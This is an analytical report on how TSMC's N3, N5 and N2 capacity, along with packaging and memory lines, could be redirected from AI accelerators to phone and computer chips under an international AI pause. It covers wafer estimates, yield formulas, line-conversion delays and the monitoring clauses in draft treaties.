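# Redirecting leading-edge chip capacity from AI accelerators to civilian chips

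## The proposal and the number of wafers involved

An AI accelerator is a data-centre chip for training or running AI models. Nvidia's graphics processors are the most common kind, and others include Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most accelerators, as well as the processors for iPhones, many Android phones and many personal computers. Governments that agreed to pause frontier AI training might also want to stop the supply of new accelerators. Redirection would let them do so without closing the factories, which would instead make civilian chips (those for phones, personal computers, cars and general-purpose servers).

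How hard it would be to redirect this capacity depends first on how much of it AI uses. A factory that gave a twentieth of its output to AI could probably find other customers for that share easily, but AI's share at TSMC in 2026 is far larger. On N3, the process used for most of the newest accelerators and many recent phone processors, AI chips take up roughly a million wafers a year and phone chips fewer than half a million.

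TSMC is a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for other firms to sell. Its factories are called fabs. When a customer such as Nvidia or Apple finishes a design, it sends the files to TSMC, a step called tape-out. TSMC then needs a mask set, the patterned plates that print that one design layer by layer onto wafers, which are silicon discs 300 mm across. Cycle time is how long a wafer takes to go from the first step in the fab to the last. A saw then cuts the finished wafer into individual chips, called dies.

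An accelerator also needs advanced packaging, such as TSMC's CoWoS, which joins one or more large dies and several stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) on a shared base. HBM is a stacked form of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of phones and computers.

A node is a generation of manufacturing process. TSMC's recent nodes, from oldest to newest, are N7, N5, N3 and N2, which the press usually writes as 7, 5, 3 and 2 nanometres. The numbers are labels for generations and do not give the physical size of every feature, as Market Business News explains in *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*. N5, N3 and N2 make up the leading edge. The industry measures capacity in wafers a month because a wafer takes up room in the fab whatever chip design is on it.

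### What governments could do with the fabs

A ban on large training runs does not by itself stop anyone from making accelerators. Companies would still want them for running existing models, which most proposals for a pause allow. An additional halt on production would freeze the stock of accelerators, while a cap would slow its growth. Neither would remove the chips already in data centres.

The case for taking that step is based on the risk of breakout, the term arms-control writers use when a government or company abandons the agreement and tries to build the forbidden system before anyone can stop it. The more accelerators it already has, the less time it needs to build the system.

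Governments could simply idle the lines. Inspectors could easily check this, but the owners would keep paying for buildings and machines that earned nothing. TSMC's budget for new plant and equipment in 2026 alone is $60 billion to $64 billion, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). Even a change far milder than a ban would hurt chipmakers. Zavier Wong, an analyst at the broker eToro, told AFP that they "would feel it quickly" if AI labs merely slowed their development of new models, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026).

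Another possibility is to let the fabs keep making accelerators but store them unused. The production lines would not have to change, and suppliers would keep their orders. But somebody, presumably a government, would have to pay for chips that no one may use and that better ones would displace within a few years. Worse, the stockpile would shorten breakout, because whoever seized it could skip making the chips, which is the slowest step.

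Some advocates of a halt want to eliminate the fabs as well as the accelerators. They reason that AI progress now depends on enormous investment in hardware, and that this hardware comes from a supply chain with very few links, nearly all of them in the United States or countries friendly to it. Governments could therefore shut the chain down and buy out the owners.

The advocates argue that the alternative is to leave the hardware in place and monitor the people who use it, and that this monitoring would have to become more intrusive each year as dangerous systems became cheaper to build. They add that consumers would lose little, because phones and laptops have barely improved in recent years.

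The argument about concentration is strong. The argument about consumers is weaker because it concerns how much phones have improved, not where their processors come from. A phone maker that lost access to N3 and N5 would have to redesign its products for older processes and then find capacity in older fabs.

Redirection keeps the fabs running without adding to the stock of AI accelerators. For it to work, civilian buyers must take the chips at a price that covers the cost of making them. The number of redirected wafers they would take at such a price is called the absorption. Governments must also accept the return lag, which is the time from permission to resume AI production to the delivery of finished accelerators at the former rate. A short lag suits the chip industry and anyone who expects the pause to end soon, but it is also the main objection to redirection, because a government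 that broke the agreement could return to the former rate just as quickly.

### What the published drafts provide

The most detailed text on these matters is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), from the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international halt to the development of superintelligent AI. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations and monitor runs above 10²². They would also gather all sizeable groups of accelerators into declared data centres, where existing models could keep running under inspection.

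Accelerator production would continue as well. Under Article VI of the draft, an inspectorate called the Coalition Technical Body would track each new AI chip from fabrication to its installation in a declared data centre. It would also monitor HBM production and the testing, packaging and assembly that follow. Production would stop only at plants the inspectors could not track, and could resume once tracking was possible.

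Scher and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that running today's models is useful and that monitoring can contain the danger. They think the supply chain is narrow enough to monitor because TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips in accelerators, and two or three companies dominate HBM.

The draft deals with redirection only briefly. Paragraph 3 of Article VI covers a monitored plant that its owner has "decommissioned or repurposed". The inspectorate would oversee the change and end its monitoring once satisfied. That rule suits a plant that can no longer make accelerators, but not a redirected N3 fab, which would keep its machines and could switch back. Inspectors might instead rely on paragraph 1, which extends monitoring to plants "potentially producing AI chips", but the draft leaves the definition of such plants to an annex that nobody has written yet.

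Paragraph 7, which matters more for the number of wafers, would let the coalition's Executive Council, initially the United States and China, limit the total number of AI chips made each year. The limit would leave room to replace ageing chips and expand modestly for approved uses, while preventing the stockpiles that make a quick breakout possible. Such a cap would free a large part of leading-edge capacity for other uses. The amount would depend on how many accelerators wear out or become obsolete each year, so even a strict cap might leave a good share of the wafers with AI.

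Scher and colleagues also describe a fallback in their notes. If monitoring proved infeasible, governments could ban all new AI chips, and inspectors would check that the fabs were making only non-AI chips or had shut down. This is the closest the draft comes to redirection, and it takes up one short paragraph of the notes.

The other main text is *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, the website of the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Its Article VI is nearly identical, with the same monitoring, the same halt at plants that inspectors cannot track and the same clause on repurposed plants, but it has no annual cap. The website's notes contain the same fallback of a complete ban.

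Neither draft provides for redirecting wafers. Neither sets how much capacity to move, addresses who would buy the chips, or limits how ready a redirected line may stay to resume AI work. The drafters treat non-AI production as continuing in the background. They expect monitoring to have small side effects on phone chips and similar products, since an inspector can recognise a current accelerator by its large HBM capacity and its matrix-multiplication circuits. That expectation is reasonable while accelerator production continues, but it gives governments little guidance on a halt that leaves more than half of N3 without orders.

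Two other provisions would affect redirection in ways the drafters do not discuss. Both drafts class any chip made on a 28-nanometre process or better as an "advanced computer chip". Parties could trade non-AI chips of this class freely among themselves, but sales to countries outside the agreement would need authorisation and tracking. Every phone processor from a redirected N3 line would fall under that rule, so chipmakers could sell these processors freely only within member countries.

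Article VIII restricts research into better fabrication of "AI-relevant chips". Because phones and accelerators use the same nodes, a broad reading could also halt progress on phone processors. Hardwareluxx's *Quartalszahlen bei TSMC* (2026) reports that TSMC plans volume production of N2's successor, A14, for 2028. Without A14, today's lines would remain the best available for longer. That might help to fill them, but customers would have less reason to replace their devices.

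Scher and colleagues concede that if governments decommissioned both the existing chips and the supply chain, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild what it needed for a breakout. They nevertheless judge that strong verification would be enough, given the political will to enforce it. Their disagreement with those who would remove the fabs is therefore about how far to trust inspectors.

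The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles is a precedent for inspecting factories that have changed their product. Inspectors could monitor former missile plants for thirteen years, and could weigh and sometimes X-ray vehicles as they left. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a chip is harder to judge from the outside than a missile. Most of the fabs are also in Taiwan, which could not easily sign such a treaty. The drafters suggest an arrangement like the one under which Taiwan accepts nuclear inspections without belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

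### From wafers to dies

A wafer yields far more phone processors than accelerators. A standard approximation gives the number of whole dies:

dies per wafer ≈ πr²/S − πd/√(2S)

Here S is the area of the die, r the radius of the wafer and d its diameter. The first term divides the area of the wafer by the area of one die. This overstates the count because dies that cross the wafer's edge are unusable. The second term subtracts the approximate number of these dies by dividing the wafer's circumference by the diagonal of a square die.

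Dividing the area of a 300 mm wafer by 100 mm², a round figure for a phone processor, gives 707 dies. Subtracting 67 for the partial dies lost at the rim leaves about 640. For a die of 800 mm², which is typical of the big dies in accelerators and close to the largest that a lithography machine can print in one exposure, the same calculation gives 88 minus 24, or about 65 dies. The larger die has eight times the area, but the wafer holds only a tenth as many because the rim wastes more than a quarter of the wafer's area, compared with less than a tenth for the smaller die.

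Defects widen the gap because a single flaw can spoil a large die as easily as a small one. The formula ignores both defects and the narrow lanes left between dies for the saw.

Redirection therefore greatly increases the number of chips. A wafer that would have held the large dies for a few dozen accelerators instead holds several hundred phone processors, all of which the phone market has to absorb. Wafers are still the better unit for comparing markets, because wafer capacity is what the fab sells.

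### What TSMC's revenue shows

TSMC does not publish how many wafers it makes for AI, but it does publish its revenue by product type and by node. The 2026 figures in the table come from Toyo Keizai's *半導体TSMCの売上高が予想上限を超え､10～12月期も2桁増収へ…AI需要は｢減速の兆しなし｣* (2026), and The Tribune's *TSMC Q3 (July- Sep) profit jumps 68.7% to USD 23.9 billion* (2026) gives the same split by node. The 2025 figures for nodes and high-performance computing come from TSMC (2025), and those for smartphones and cars come from TweakTown's *TSMC posts $33.1 billion for the quarter, its best quarter in history* (2025).

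| | Third quarter 2025 | Third quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Share of total revenue** | | |
| High-performance computing | 57% | 68% |
| Smartphones | 30% | 21% |
| Cars | 5% | 4% |
| **Share of wafer revenue** | | |
| N2 | none reported | 8% |
| N3 | 23% | 33% |
| N5 | 37% | 28% |
| N7 | 14% | 10% |

The 68% covers TSMC's whole high-performance computing category, which, as TweakTown points out, includes desktop and laptop processors, custom chips for game consoles and ordinary data-centre processors as well as AI accelerators. AI's share is therefore smaller than 68%. A good part of the category is already civilian, and a pause would not affect that part.

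TSMC's total revenue rose from $33.1 billion to $46.7 billion over the year. Multiplying these totals by each segment's share gives about $9.9 billion from smartphones in 2025 and $9.8 billion in 2026, so phone makers' spending at TSMC barely changed. Revenue from high-performance computing rose from about $19 billion to about $32 billion, which accounts for nearly all of TSMC's growth. AI chips, together with the processors and networking chips used alongside them, probably account for most of that increase.

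Revenue is a poor guide to wafer counts, because a wafer on a new node sells for far more than one on an old node. TSMC shipped 4.476 million wafers of all kinds in the third quarter of 2026, according to Hardwareluxx. N3 accounted for a third of the wafer revenue but, by the capacity figures below, only about a tenth of the wafers.

### AI's share of N3

The best public estimate of AI's share comes from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells models of the chip supply chain. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) says N3 began in 2023 as a process for phones and personal computers. Apple used it for iPhone and Mac processors, Qualcomm and MediaTek for Android phones, and Intel for laptops and desktops.

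In 2026 the main accelerator families are converging on the N3 node. Nvidia is moving from Blackwell, which uses a version of N5, to Rubin, which uses N3. Google's TPU v7, Amazon's Trainium3 and much of the silicon in AMD's accelerators are also made on N3. Large-scale redirection is conceivable because accelerators and phone processors are now made on the same process.

Chiam and colleagues estimate that AI will take just under 60% of N3 output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. They estimate that smartphones will use 437,000 N3 wafers in 2026, and that most of the other non-AI wafers will go to computer processors. The public part of their analysis does not give the total number of N3 wafers, so the number used for AI has to come from another source.

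Analysts and press reports put TSMC's N3 capacity in 2026 at 130,000 to 175,000 wafers a month, or 1.6 to 2.1 million a year. Sixty per cent of that is 0.9 to 1.3 million wafers, two to three times what phones use. These figures rest on outside estimates, none of which TSMC has confirmed. Treating capacity as output should introduce little error, since Chiam and colleagues expect TSMC to run N3 at more than 100% of nominal capacity in the second half of the year.

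The estimates are also consistent with each other. If phones take 437,000 wafers and all non-AI chips, including those for phones, take about 40% of output, total output cannot be much below 1.1 million wafers. The assumed capacity would leave 200,000 to 400,000 wafers for laptop and desktop processors and other non-AI chips, which is plausible.

When the estimate appeared in March, phone makers had placed orders on the assumption that sales would grow slightly, but Chiam and colleagues already saw signs that sales would fall by more than a tenth. Phones may therefore have used fewer than 437,000 wafers, with the difference going to AI chips.

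Their "AI" category also includes chips other than accelerators, such as the host processors that sit beside accelerators in a server (Nvidia's Vera, for example) and networking chips like the switches that link accelerators together. A ban on accelerators alone would not forbid these chips, but it would eliminate most of the orders for them. The broad figure is therefore probably the right one for counting empty capacity, even if some host processors could be sold as ordinary server chips.

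If phones had to absorb all of this capacity, they would use 1.4 to 1.7 million N3 wafers a year instead of 437,000, three to four times as many. At 640 dies a wafer, the redirected wafers alone would yield 600 to 800 million phone-sized dies a year before defects. No one proposes putting all of the capacity into phones, but the figure gives an idea of how much civilian products would have to absorb.

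Leaving the same wafer capacity idle would cost TSMC about a fifth of its wafer revenue, assuming AI wafers sell for the same price as other N3 wafers. They make up 60% of N3 wafers, and N3 brings in 33% of the company's wafer revenue. Idling the capacity for accelerators still made on N5 would add to the loss.

### The N5 family and N2

The figure of a million wafers covers only the N3 node. Heise's *TSMC achieves record revenue and doesn't believe in a bursting AI bubble* notes that Nvidia's Blackwell and AMD's MI300 accelerators belong to the N5 family, which includes the improved versions that TSMC sells as N4. Chiam and colleagues expect Nvidia to ship more Blackwell than Rubin chips in 2026, so a production pause would also empty many N5 lines. There appears to be no public estimate of AI's share of N5, as there is for N3.

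N5 brought in 28% of TSMC's wafer revenue and N3 brought in 33%. Because an N5 wafer costs less than an N3 wafer, TSMC must have sold at least roughly 85% as many N5 wafers as N3 wafers, or 1.3 to 1.8 million at an annual rate. If AI took half of the N5 wafers, a guess to give a sense of scale, another 0.7 to 0.9 million wafers a year would need a new use, and the total across both nodes would be around two million a year.

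The same reasoning gives an upper limit for N2, because an N2 wafer costs more. N2 made up 8% of TSMC's wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026, which implies sales of at most 0.4 to 0.5 million wafers at an annual rate. AMD's MI400 accelerators use N2 for their compute dies, and many of the next phone processors will use it too. There also seems to be no public figure for AI's share of N2, but the node's output in 2026 is too small to change the overall estimate much.

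That will not last, because TSMC expects the capacity of the N2 family to more than double in 2027, according to 聯合新聞網's *整理包／「掌握每一個機會」產業景氣風向球 台積電法說會八大重點一次看* (2026), and it is adding N3 fabs in Taiwan and abroad. Hardwareluxx reports that it also intends to convert N5 capacity to N3. Even with no new capacity, AI would use 1.3 to 1.8 million N3 wafers in 2027 if it took the 86% share that Chiam and colleagues forecast.

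Part of that rise comes from phone makers moving from N3 to N2, which complicates redirection. If a government ordered N3 lines back to phone processors in 2027, phone makers' newest designs would already be on N2.

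## Changing which chip a production line makes

A fab can change products without stopping or buying new machines. TSMC's leading-edge fabs make chips for many customers, and a scanner may expose a wafer of iPhone processors and then a wafer of Nvidia GPUs a few minutes later. How soon a redirected line produces civilian chips depends mainly on whether a customer has a suitable design ready. If Apple wants more of a processor that TSMC already makes on N3, the first extra chips should arrive in four to ten months. If a chip company must first redesign a processor for N3, the wait is roughly two to three years.

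### A wafer's route through the fab

An overhead rail system carries blank wafers from machine to machine in sealed boxes of up to 25. To make one layer, a deposition tool coats the wafer with a thin film, and another machine spreads light-sensitive resist over it. A scanner then projects a mask's pattern onto the resist. A developer washes away part of the resist, and an etch tool cuts the pattern into the film beneath. The finest layers need a scanner that uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, while older deep-ultraviolet machines print the coarser ones. An N3 wafer goes through this loop roughly eighty times, with cleaning, polishing and measurement in between, so the full process takes more than a thousand steps.

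The fab builds the transistors first and then the copper wiring above them, in a dozen or more metal layers that grow coarser towards the top. A tester then touches each die with fine needles and runs a test programme. Dies that pass go on to packaging and a final test.

All chips made on a node use the same machines and materials and nearly all the same recipes, which are the settings (temperature, gas flow, duration) for each machine at each step. TSMC fixes the recipes when it develops the node. Its customers must design their chips to suit them by following design rules, such as the minimum width of a wire and the minimum gap between wires.

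Each product has its own mask set, number of metal layers, test programme and card of needles that fits the die's contacts, along with a few optional features such as extra capacitors. Engineers also adjust some exposure, etch and polishing settings to the density of the pattern. Customers choose among variants of the node, which differ in some recipes and design rules. The N3 variants include N3B, N3E, N3P and the automotive N3A.

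The masks for the transistors are as specific to a chip design as those for the wiring, so a half-finished accelerator wafer cannot become a phone wafer, even if only its first layer has been patterned. A government that halted accelerator production would have to decide whether TSMC should finish the wafers in progress or scrap them. At AI's present share of N3, and with each wafer spending three to five months in the fab, between 230,000 and 525,000 AI wafers are in progress on the node at any time.

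Chiam and colleagues estimate that a quarter of the N3 wafers that phones use in 2026, or about 109,000, would make some 700,000 of Nvidia's Rubin GPUs. That is only about six per wafer, perhaps because each GPU contains several dies and the estimate allows for defects and companion chips. At the same rate, the wafers in progress would make roughly 1.5 to 3.4 million Rubins if all of them were used for Rubins. If a ban covered only new wafers, finished accelerator wafers would keep coming out of the fab for another three to five months.

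### How TSMC divides its wafers

TSMC's management describes leading-edge capacity as a pool shared by different kinds of chips. In *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (July 2026), an analyst asked how demand would grow for GPUs, other accelerators and central processors (CPUs). C.C. Wei, the chairman and chief executive, gave no numbers but said that all of them used "the same kind of leading-edge technologies", and that TSMC was working with customers to balance wafer allocation among CPUs, GPUs and XPUs (custom AI chips).

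The CPUs he was discussing mostly go into AI data centres, where software agents have revived demand for them. His answer is therefore good evidence that TSMC can shift wafers between GPUs and server processors, but it does not directly concern phones. Better evidence for phones is the list of N3 users he gave in TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026): smartphones, high-performance computing and AI (including the base dies under HBM stacks), cars and connected devices.

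TSMC and outside analysts disagree about how the company chooses among these customers. Wei insisted in April that TSMC does not "play favorites", but Chiam and colleagues think AI customers get clear priority because their larger dies and more complex packages bring in more money and their orders have driven most of TSMC's growth. The dispute is about commercial policy, and neither side suggests that the machines prevent TSMC from giving an AI customer's wafers to a phone maker. Chiam and colleagues use simple division to estimate the effect of moving wafers from phone makers to AI customers, subject to the supply of memory and packaging.

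### Adding up the delay

The time between an order to redirect a line and the first civilian chips is roughly a sum:

delay = line conversion + design or porting + masks + cycle time + packaging and test + customer qualification

Porting means rebuilding an existing design for a different process. During customer qualification, the buyer checks that the chips work reliably in its products. A chip already in production skips several of these steps, and some steps can overlap, so adding up the time for every step tends to overstate the delay.

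TSMC does not publish these times for each node. Most of the ranges below are working estimates based on chip-industry rules of thumb, and only some can be checked against disclosures by TSMC and its customers.

A common rule for estimating cycle time allows one to two days for each mask layer, so a chip with about eighty layers would take 80 to 160 days, or roughly three to five months. TSMC's accounts give a similar figure. TSMC reported 80 days of inventory at the end of the first quarter of 2026 and 87 at the end of the second. Accountants value a part-finished wafer at the cost incurred so far, which averages about half the final cost. If the inventory were all wafers in progress, 80 to 87 days would therefore mean a cycle time of 160 to 174 days. The true average must be shorter, because some of the inventory is raw material and finished goods, and the start of N2 production has increased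 the total.

The schedule for Amazon's Trainium3 is also consistent with a cycle time of three to five months. Chiam and colleagues report that its wafers began entering the fab in early 2026, for a large rise in output in the second half of the year. That is about half a year from first wafers to large deliveries, including a complicated packaging stage.

The lengths of the other steps are less certain. Making a full leading-edge mask set takes perhaps one to two months, although the fab can begin once it has the masks for the first layers. Phone-type packaging and testing add another one or two months. A buyer might spend three to six months qualifying a new phone or computer chip, but little or no time on one that it already sells. Car makers take much longer to qualify a chip.

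| Months | More of a chip already on N3 | Civilian chip ported to N3 | N5 line converted to N3, existing N3 chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line conversion | none | none | 6–18 |
| Design or porting | none | 12–18 | none |
| Masks | 0–1 | 1–2 | 0–1 |
| Cycle time | 3–5 | 5–9, for a prototype run and a production run | 3–5 |
| Packaging and test | 1–2 | 1–2 | 1–2 |
| Customer qualification | 0–2 | 3–6 | 0–2 |
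| **Total** | **4–10** | **22–37** | **10–28** |

### More wafers of a chip already in production

Apple's A19, the processor in the iPhone 17, uses the N3P variant, as do the AI accelerators Rubin and Trainium3. Suppose that on 1 January governments forbid TSMC from starting any more wafers for those two accelerators, and Apple agrees to take the capacity for the A19.

Apple has no design work to do, and TSMC already has the masks. The fab releases a box of A19 wafers in place of a scheduled box of Rubin wafers, and its computers load the A19 recipes at each machine. The first additional wafers come out between April and June. Packaging and testing take another month or two, so the extra processors reach Apple's assemblers between May and the beginning of August. If TSMC has to use a building that has never made the A19, it will need another copy of the masks and Apple may want to qualify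 the building, which could delay delivery until November.

Once the first extra phone wafers are finished, the rest follow at the full rate, because each accelerator wafer that TSMC does not start makes room for a phone wafer. Output from a new fab builds up more slowly, since engineers need a year or more to bring the machines up to speed.

However, only designs already on the node can move this quickly, and once phone makers have moved to N2, any extra A19s will be older chips. Chiam and colleagues expect companies that cannot get enough N3 wafers during the shortage either to keep selling existing products for longer or to go directly to N2. A redirected N3 line would suit companies that kept their old products, but those that had gone to N2 would have little use for it unless they kept selling their N3 chips in cheaper models or ported their new chips back to N3.

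### Moving a civilian design to the node

Mid-range phone processors are an obvious source of additional orders, since many of them still use N4, N6 or older processes. Engineers porting one from N4 to N3P keep the chip's logical description, which specifies what each part computes and how the parts communicate. Software then translates that description into standard circuits from the N3P library, places them on the die and wires them together.

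Memory blocks, power control and the links to cameras, screens and external DRAM do not translate automatically because they depend on the exact electrical behaviour of the transistors. Engineers redraw them or license new versions. The designers must then show that every signal arrives on time and that no part of the die overheats. All this might take 12 to 18 months for a complicated processor.

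After tape-out, TSMC needs a month or two to make the masks and two to four months to run prototype wafers, which fabs often process ahead of normal production. The customer spends three to six months testing the prototypes in phones, and commonly finds at least one fault that requires new masks for some layers. A production run then takes three to five months, and packaging takes another one or two. On these estimates, a company that began porting when a pause started would have its first chips for sale 22 to 37 months later.

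TSMC's schedule for A14, the node after N2, gives an upper bound on the second half of this process, from tape-out to volume production. Wei said in TSMC's July call that customers were already taping out A14 designs, with early production to begin in 2027 and volume production in 2028. That is a gap of 18 months or more. My sum allows 10 to 19 months for the same stages on N3, which is reasonable because TSMC has already developed N3.

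Ports between variants of the same node are faster because TSMC designs the variants to make porting easier. For example, the planned A13 process is a 97% optical shrink of A14 with compatible design rules, so customers can reuse existing circuit blocks. N3P is similarly related to N3E. If such a port takes three to six months instead of 12 to 18, the total time falls to between one and two years.

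Even that may be too slow, because if the pause lasted a year, AI companies could reclaim the line before the ported chip went on sale. A phone-chip company would also have to spend heavily on engineers and masks without knowing how long the capacity would remain available. Ports make sense if governments have committed to a pause of several years. In a shorter pause, the extra wafers would have to go to chips already on N3 or N5.

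### Converting a line from one node to another

TSMC is already converting capacity between nodes to relieve the AI shortage. Wei said in TSMC's April call that the company was converting N5 tools in Tainan to support N3, and Evertiq's *TSMC to build another 3nm fab in Tainan* (2026) reports that the work continued in October.

The two nodes both use FinFETs, transistors whose channel stands up from the silicon like a fin, and both need EUV scanners. TSMC can therefore keep many of the machines where they are. It still has to add some etch and deposition tools, load the N3 recipes and run test wafers until the results match those of its existing N3 lines.

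A line converted from N5 to N3 makes fewer wafers than before, because N3 needs more EUV exposures. Industry estimates are about 14 EUV layers for N5 and 19 for N3E. If the EUV scanners are the bottleneck, scanners that could process 50,000 N5 wafers a month could process only about 37,000 N3E wafers.

TSMC has not disclosed how long a conversion takes, but the growth of N3 capacity gives some indication. *TSMC, AI 수요에 첨단 반도체 증산⋯美·日 생산도 확대* (정, 2026), citing Taiwan's United Daily News, puts N3 capacity at 120,000 to 130,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 and forecasts 180,000 at the end of 2026 and 210,000 by the middle of 2027. None of the new N3 fabs that Wei announced in April begins volume production before 2027, so the increase of 50,000 to 60,000 wafers a month during 2026 must come from existing buildings, through converted N5 tools, newly bought machines and higher productivity.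 TSMC has not confirmed these press figures, and they do not separate conversion from the other sources of growth, so they give only an upper limit on the pace of conversion.

Suppose TSMC converts N5 lines from making 50,000 Blackwell wafers a month to making N3 phone processors. At the 2026 rate of expansion, adding 37,000 N3 wafers a month would take seven to nine months. Conversion alone would take longer, and longer still if TSMC had to wait for new tools. Making an existing phone chip would then take another four to ten months. Some chips would arrive earlier, because the first converted machines could start work well before the last.

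During a pause, however, TSMC would have little reason to convert N5 lines to N3. The pause would leave more than half of N3 capacity unused, and conversions would add to the surplus. TSMC would do better to leave N5 as it is and look for customers whose chips already use it. The conversions are useful mainly as evidence of how much equipment the nodes share.

TSMC also shares capacity between nodes without converting whole lines. Wei said in both calls that it does so flexibly among N7, N5 and N3, and Chiam and colleagues report that it has other fabs process some N3 layers. The upper metal layers of an N3 chip are coarse enough for older equipment, so a fab with spare machines can process them and leave the scarce N3 tools for the fine layers. The same arrangement could help in a pause, when N3 fabs would have machines to spare for N5 or N7 products.

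Wei's list does not include N2. N2 replaces the FinFET with a nanosheet transistor, in which the gate surrounds thin horizontal sheets of silicon, and making it requires steps that the older nodes do not use. Many of the scanners and other machines could still be used, but converting an N3 line to N2 would be a larger job than converting N5 to N3.

Converting a line across a wider technology gap saves some construction, because the building already exists, but requires largely new equipment. Hartware's *TSMC konvertiert Fertigungskapazitäten von 28 zu 4 Nanometer* (2026), citing the research firm TrendForce, describes a plan to turn 22- and 28-nanometre lines at Fab 15A in Taichung into 4-nanometre capacity. The older lines don't use EUV, so TSMC has to remove or relocate the old equipment and install modern scanners, at a reported cost of more than $2.7 billion. Some of the old machines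 will go to its new plant in Dresden.

### Moving a design to another foundry

These delays apply to a chip company that already works with TSMC. A company whose chips are made by Samsung or Intel has to learn TSMC's process. Asked in July about customers who might leave TSMC for those rivals, Wei said it took "about five years" to learn a foundry's technology, try it on test chips, prepare the capacity and ramp up production.

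He had given a breakdown in January. According to TSMC, a customer needs two to three years to make full use of an advanced technology and design its product, and another one to two years to increase production once the product is approved. That adds up to three to five years, so "about five" is the upper end of his range.

Moving a chip design between foundries takes so long because their nodes have little in common beyond the label. The transistors behave differently, the design rules differ, and a circuit block licensed for one node will not work on the other. The customer's engineers also have to learn by experiment which layouts a new process prints reliably, though they can reuse much of that knowledge when moving between TSMC nodes.

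Wei has an interest in persuading investors that customers cannot leave. Some evidence also suggests that the barrier is lower for a company that plans ahead. Chiam and colleagues report that Tesla is developing its AI5 and AI6 chips for Samsung and TSMC in parallel. This takes more engineering work, but it removes most of the delay if one foundry becomes unavailable.

In a short pause, chips now made by Samsung or Intel could not move to TSMC's empty lines in time, so most buyers of the freed capacity would have to be existing TSMC customers. If the halt covered only TSMC, most accelerator designers would need years to move to another manufacturer, but one that had already prepared a version of its chip for that manufacturer could move much sooner.

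### How interchangeable the capacity really is

The main accelerators use the same variants of N3 as recent phone and computer processors. This lessens the most obvious obstacle to moving wafers freely between them, which is that N3 has several variants.

| Variant | AI accelerators | Phone and computer processors |
|---|---|---|
| N3B | none of the main families | Apple A17 Pro and M3; Intel Lunar Lake and Arrow Lake |
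| N3E | Google TPU v7 | Apple A18 and M4 |
| N3P | Nvidia Rubin, Amazon Trainium3 | Apple A19 and M5 |

N3B, the original version of the node, is harder to switch to. Chiam and colleagues note that it had trouble with yield, the share of dies that work, and that N3E uses far fewer EUV layers. Capacity TSMC had been using for N3E or N3P would therefore produce fewer wafers of an N3B chip, and Intel's designers could not simply switch to N3E because its design rules are different. But N3B is a small and ageing part of the market, so this affects few of the potential buyers.

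Yield also favours the move from accelerators to phones. In the simplest model, the share of dies without a defect is

yield = e^(−D × S)

where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and S is the area of the die. With 0.1 defects per square centimetre, an assumed figure for a mature process, a phone processor of 1 cm² has a yield of about 90%. An accelerator die of 8 cm² has a yield of about 45%. Of the 640 phone dies on a wafer, some 580 would work, against 29 of the 65 large ones. Real accelerators do better than that, because the designer can switch off faulty sections and sell the rest.

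A process clean enough for accelerators is therefore more than clean enough for phones. For this reason, foundries have usually started new nodes with phone chips and moved to large dies after reducing the defects. A product new to the fab can still have its own weaknesses, such as a wiring pattern that prints badly, which engineers may need some months to correct. This affects ported chips much more than those already in production.

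Mask-making should not delay extra orders for an existing chip either. An EUV scanner exposes over a hundred wafers an hour, so a single mask could in principle pattern more than 70,000 wafers a month. TSMC would want spares and separate copies for each fab, but tripling phone production would require only a few additional mask sets for each design.

Ported chips need complete new mask sets, and a rush of orders could cause a queue. TSMC does not disclose its mask-making capacity, and its reports combine spending on mask-making with spending on advanced packaging and testing. A long queue seems unlikely, though, because the pause would stop new accelerator designs, which now use part of that capacity.

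Testing could be a tighter constraint. A phone wafer has ten times as many dies to test as an AI wafer, although each takes less time. Wei said in TSMC's July call that testers were in short supply because some customers' products need more of them. If those products are mainly AI chips, as seems likely, halting AI chip production would free testers for civilian chips. Each chip design needs its own needle cards, but suppliers could make more while the wafers were still in the fab.

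The capacity may become less interchangeable as AI and phone chips adopt different processes. TSMC's A16, a member of the N2 family, is due to enter volume production in the second half of 2026. It delivers power through the back of the wafer, which leaves more room for signal wiring on the front, and TSMC recommends it for certain high-performance chips with complex wiring and dense power networks. An A16 line could probably make ordinary N2 phone processors, since the two share much of the transistor process, but the machines for the back of the wafer would be idle. TSMC plans to bring back-side power to the A14 generation with A12 in 2029.

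## Packaging and memory lines built for AI chips

Besides processor wafers, accelerators need advanced packaging and HBM, and suppliers have built large lines for both. During a pause, most of the CoWoS packaging lines would have no civilian work. The memory lines are easier to redirect because Samsung, SK hynix and Micron make HBM from the same kind of wafers as ordinary DRAM. Using all the HBM wafers for ordinary DRAM would meet roughly a quarter of 2026 demand. Redirection depends on this extra memory, because phones and laptops need DRAM as well as processors.

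### From finished wafer to accelerator

After testing and sawing an accelerator wafer, TSMC discards or downgrades the faulty dies, because a bad one would ruin the expensive memory later mounted beside it.

The next part is the interposer, a slab of silicon with fine wiring and usually no transistors. TSMC makes interposers on separate wafers. Copper-filled holes called through-silicon vias (TSVs) carry power and signals between the interposer's top and bottom. Machines solder the processor dies and HBM stacks side by side onto the interposer wafer and fill the gaps with resin. A saw then cuts the wafer into separate assemblies, and TSMC mounts each one on a substrate, a board of resin and copper layers that spreads the contacts far enough apart to connect to a circuit board. The name CoWoS, for "chip on wafer on substrate", describes this order. A lid and a final test complete the accelerator.

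CoWoS-L, a newer version of CoWoS, has an interposer made mostly of resin, with small silicon bridges where the dies meet. Intel's rival method, EMIB-T, has no interposer and puts the bridges inside the substrate, as TecnoAndroid's *TSMC CoWoS* explains.

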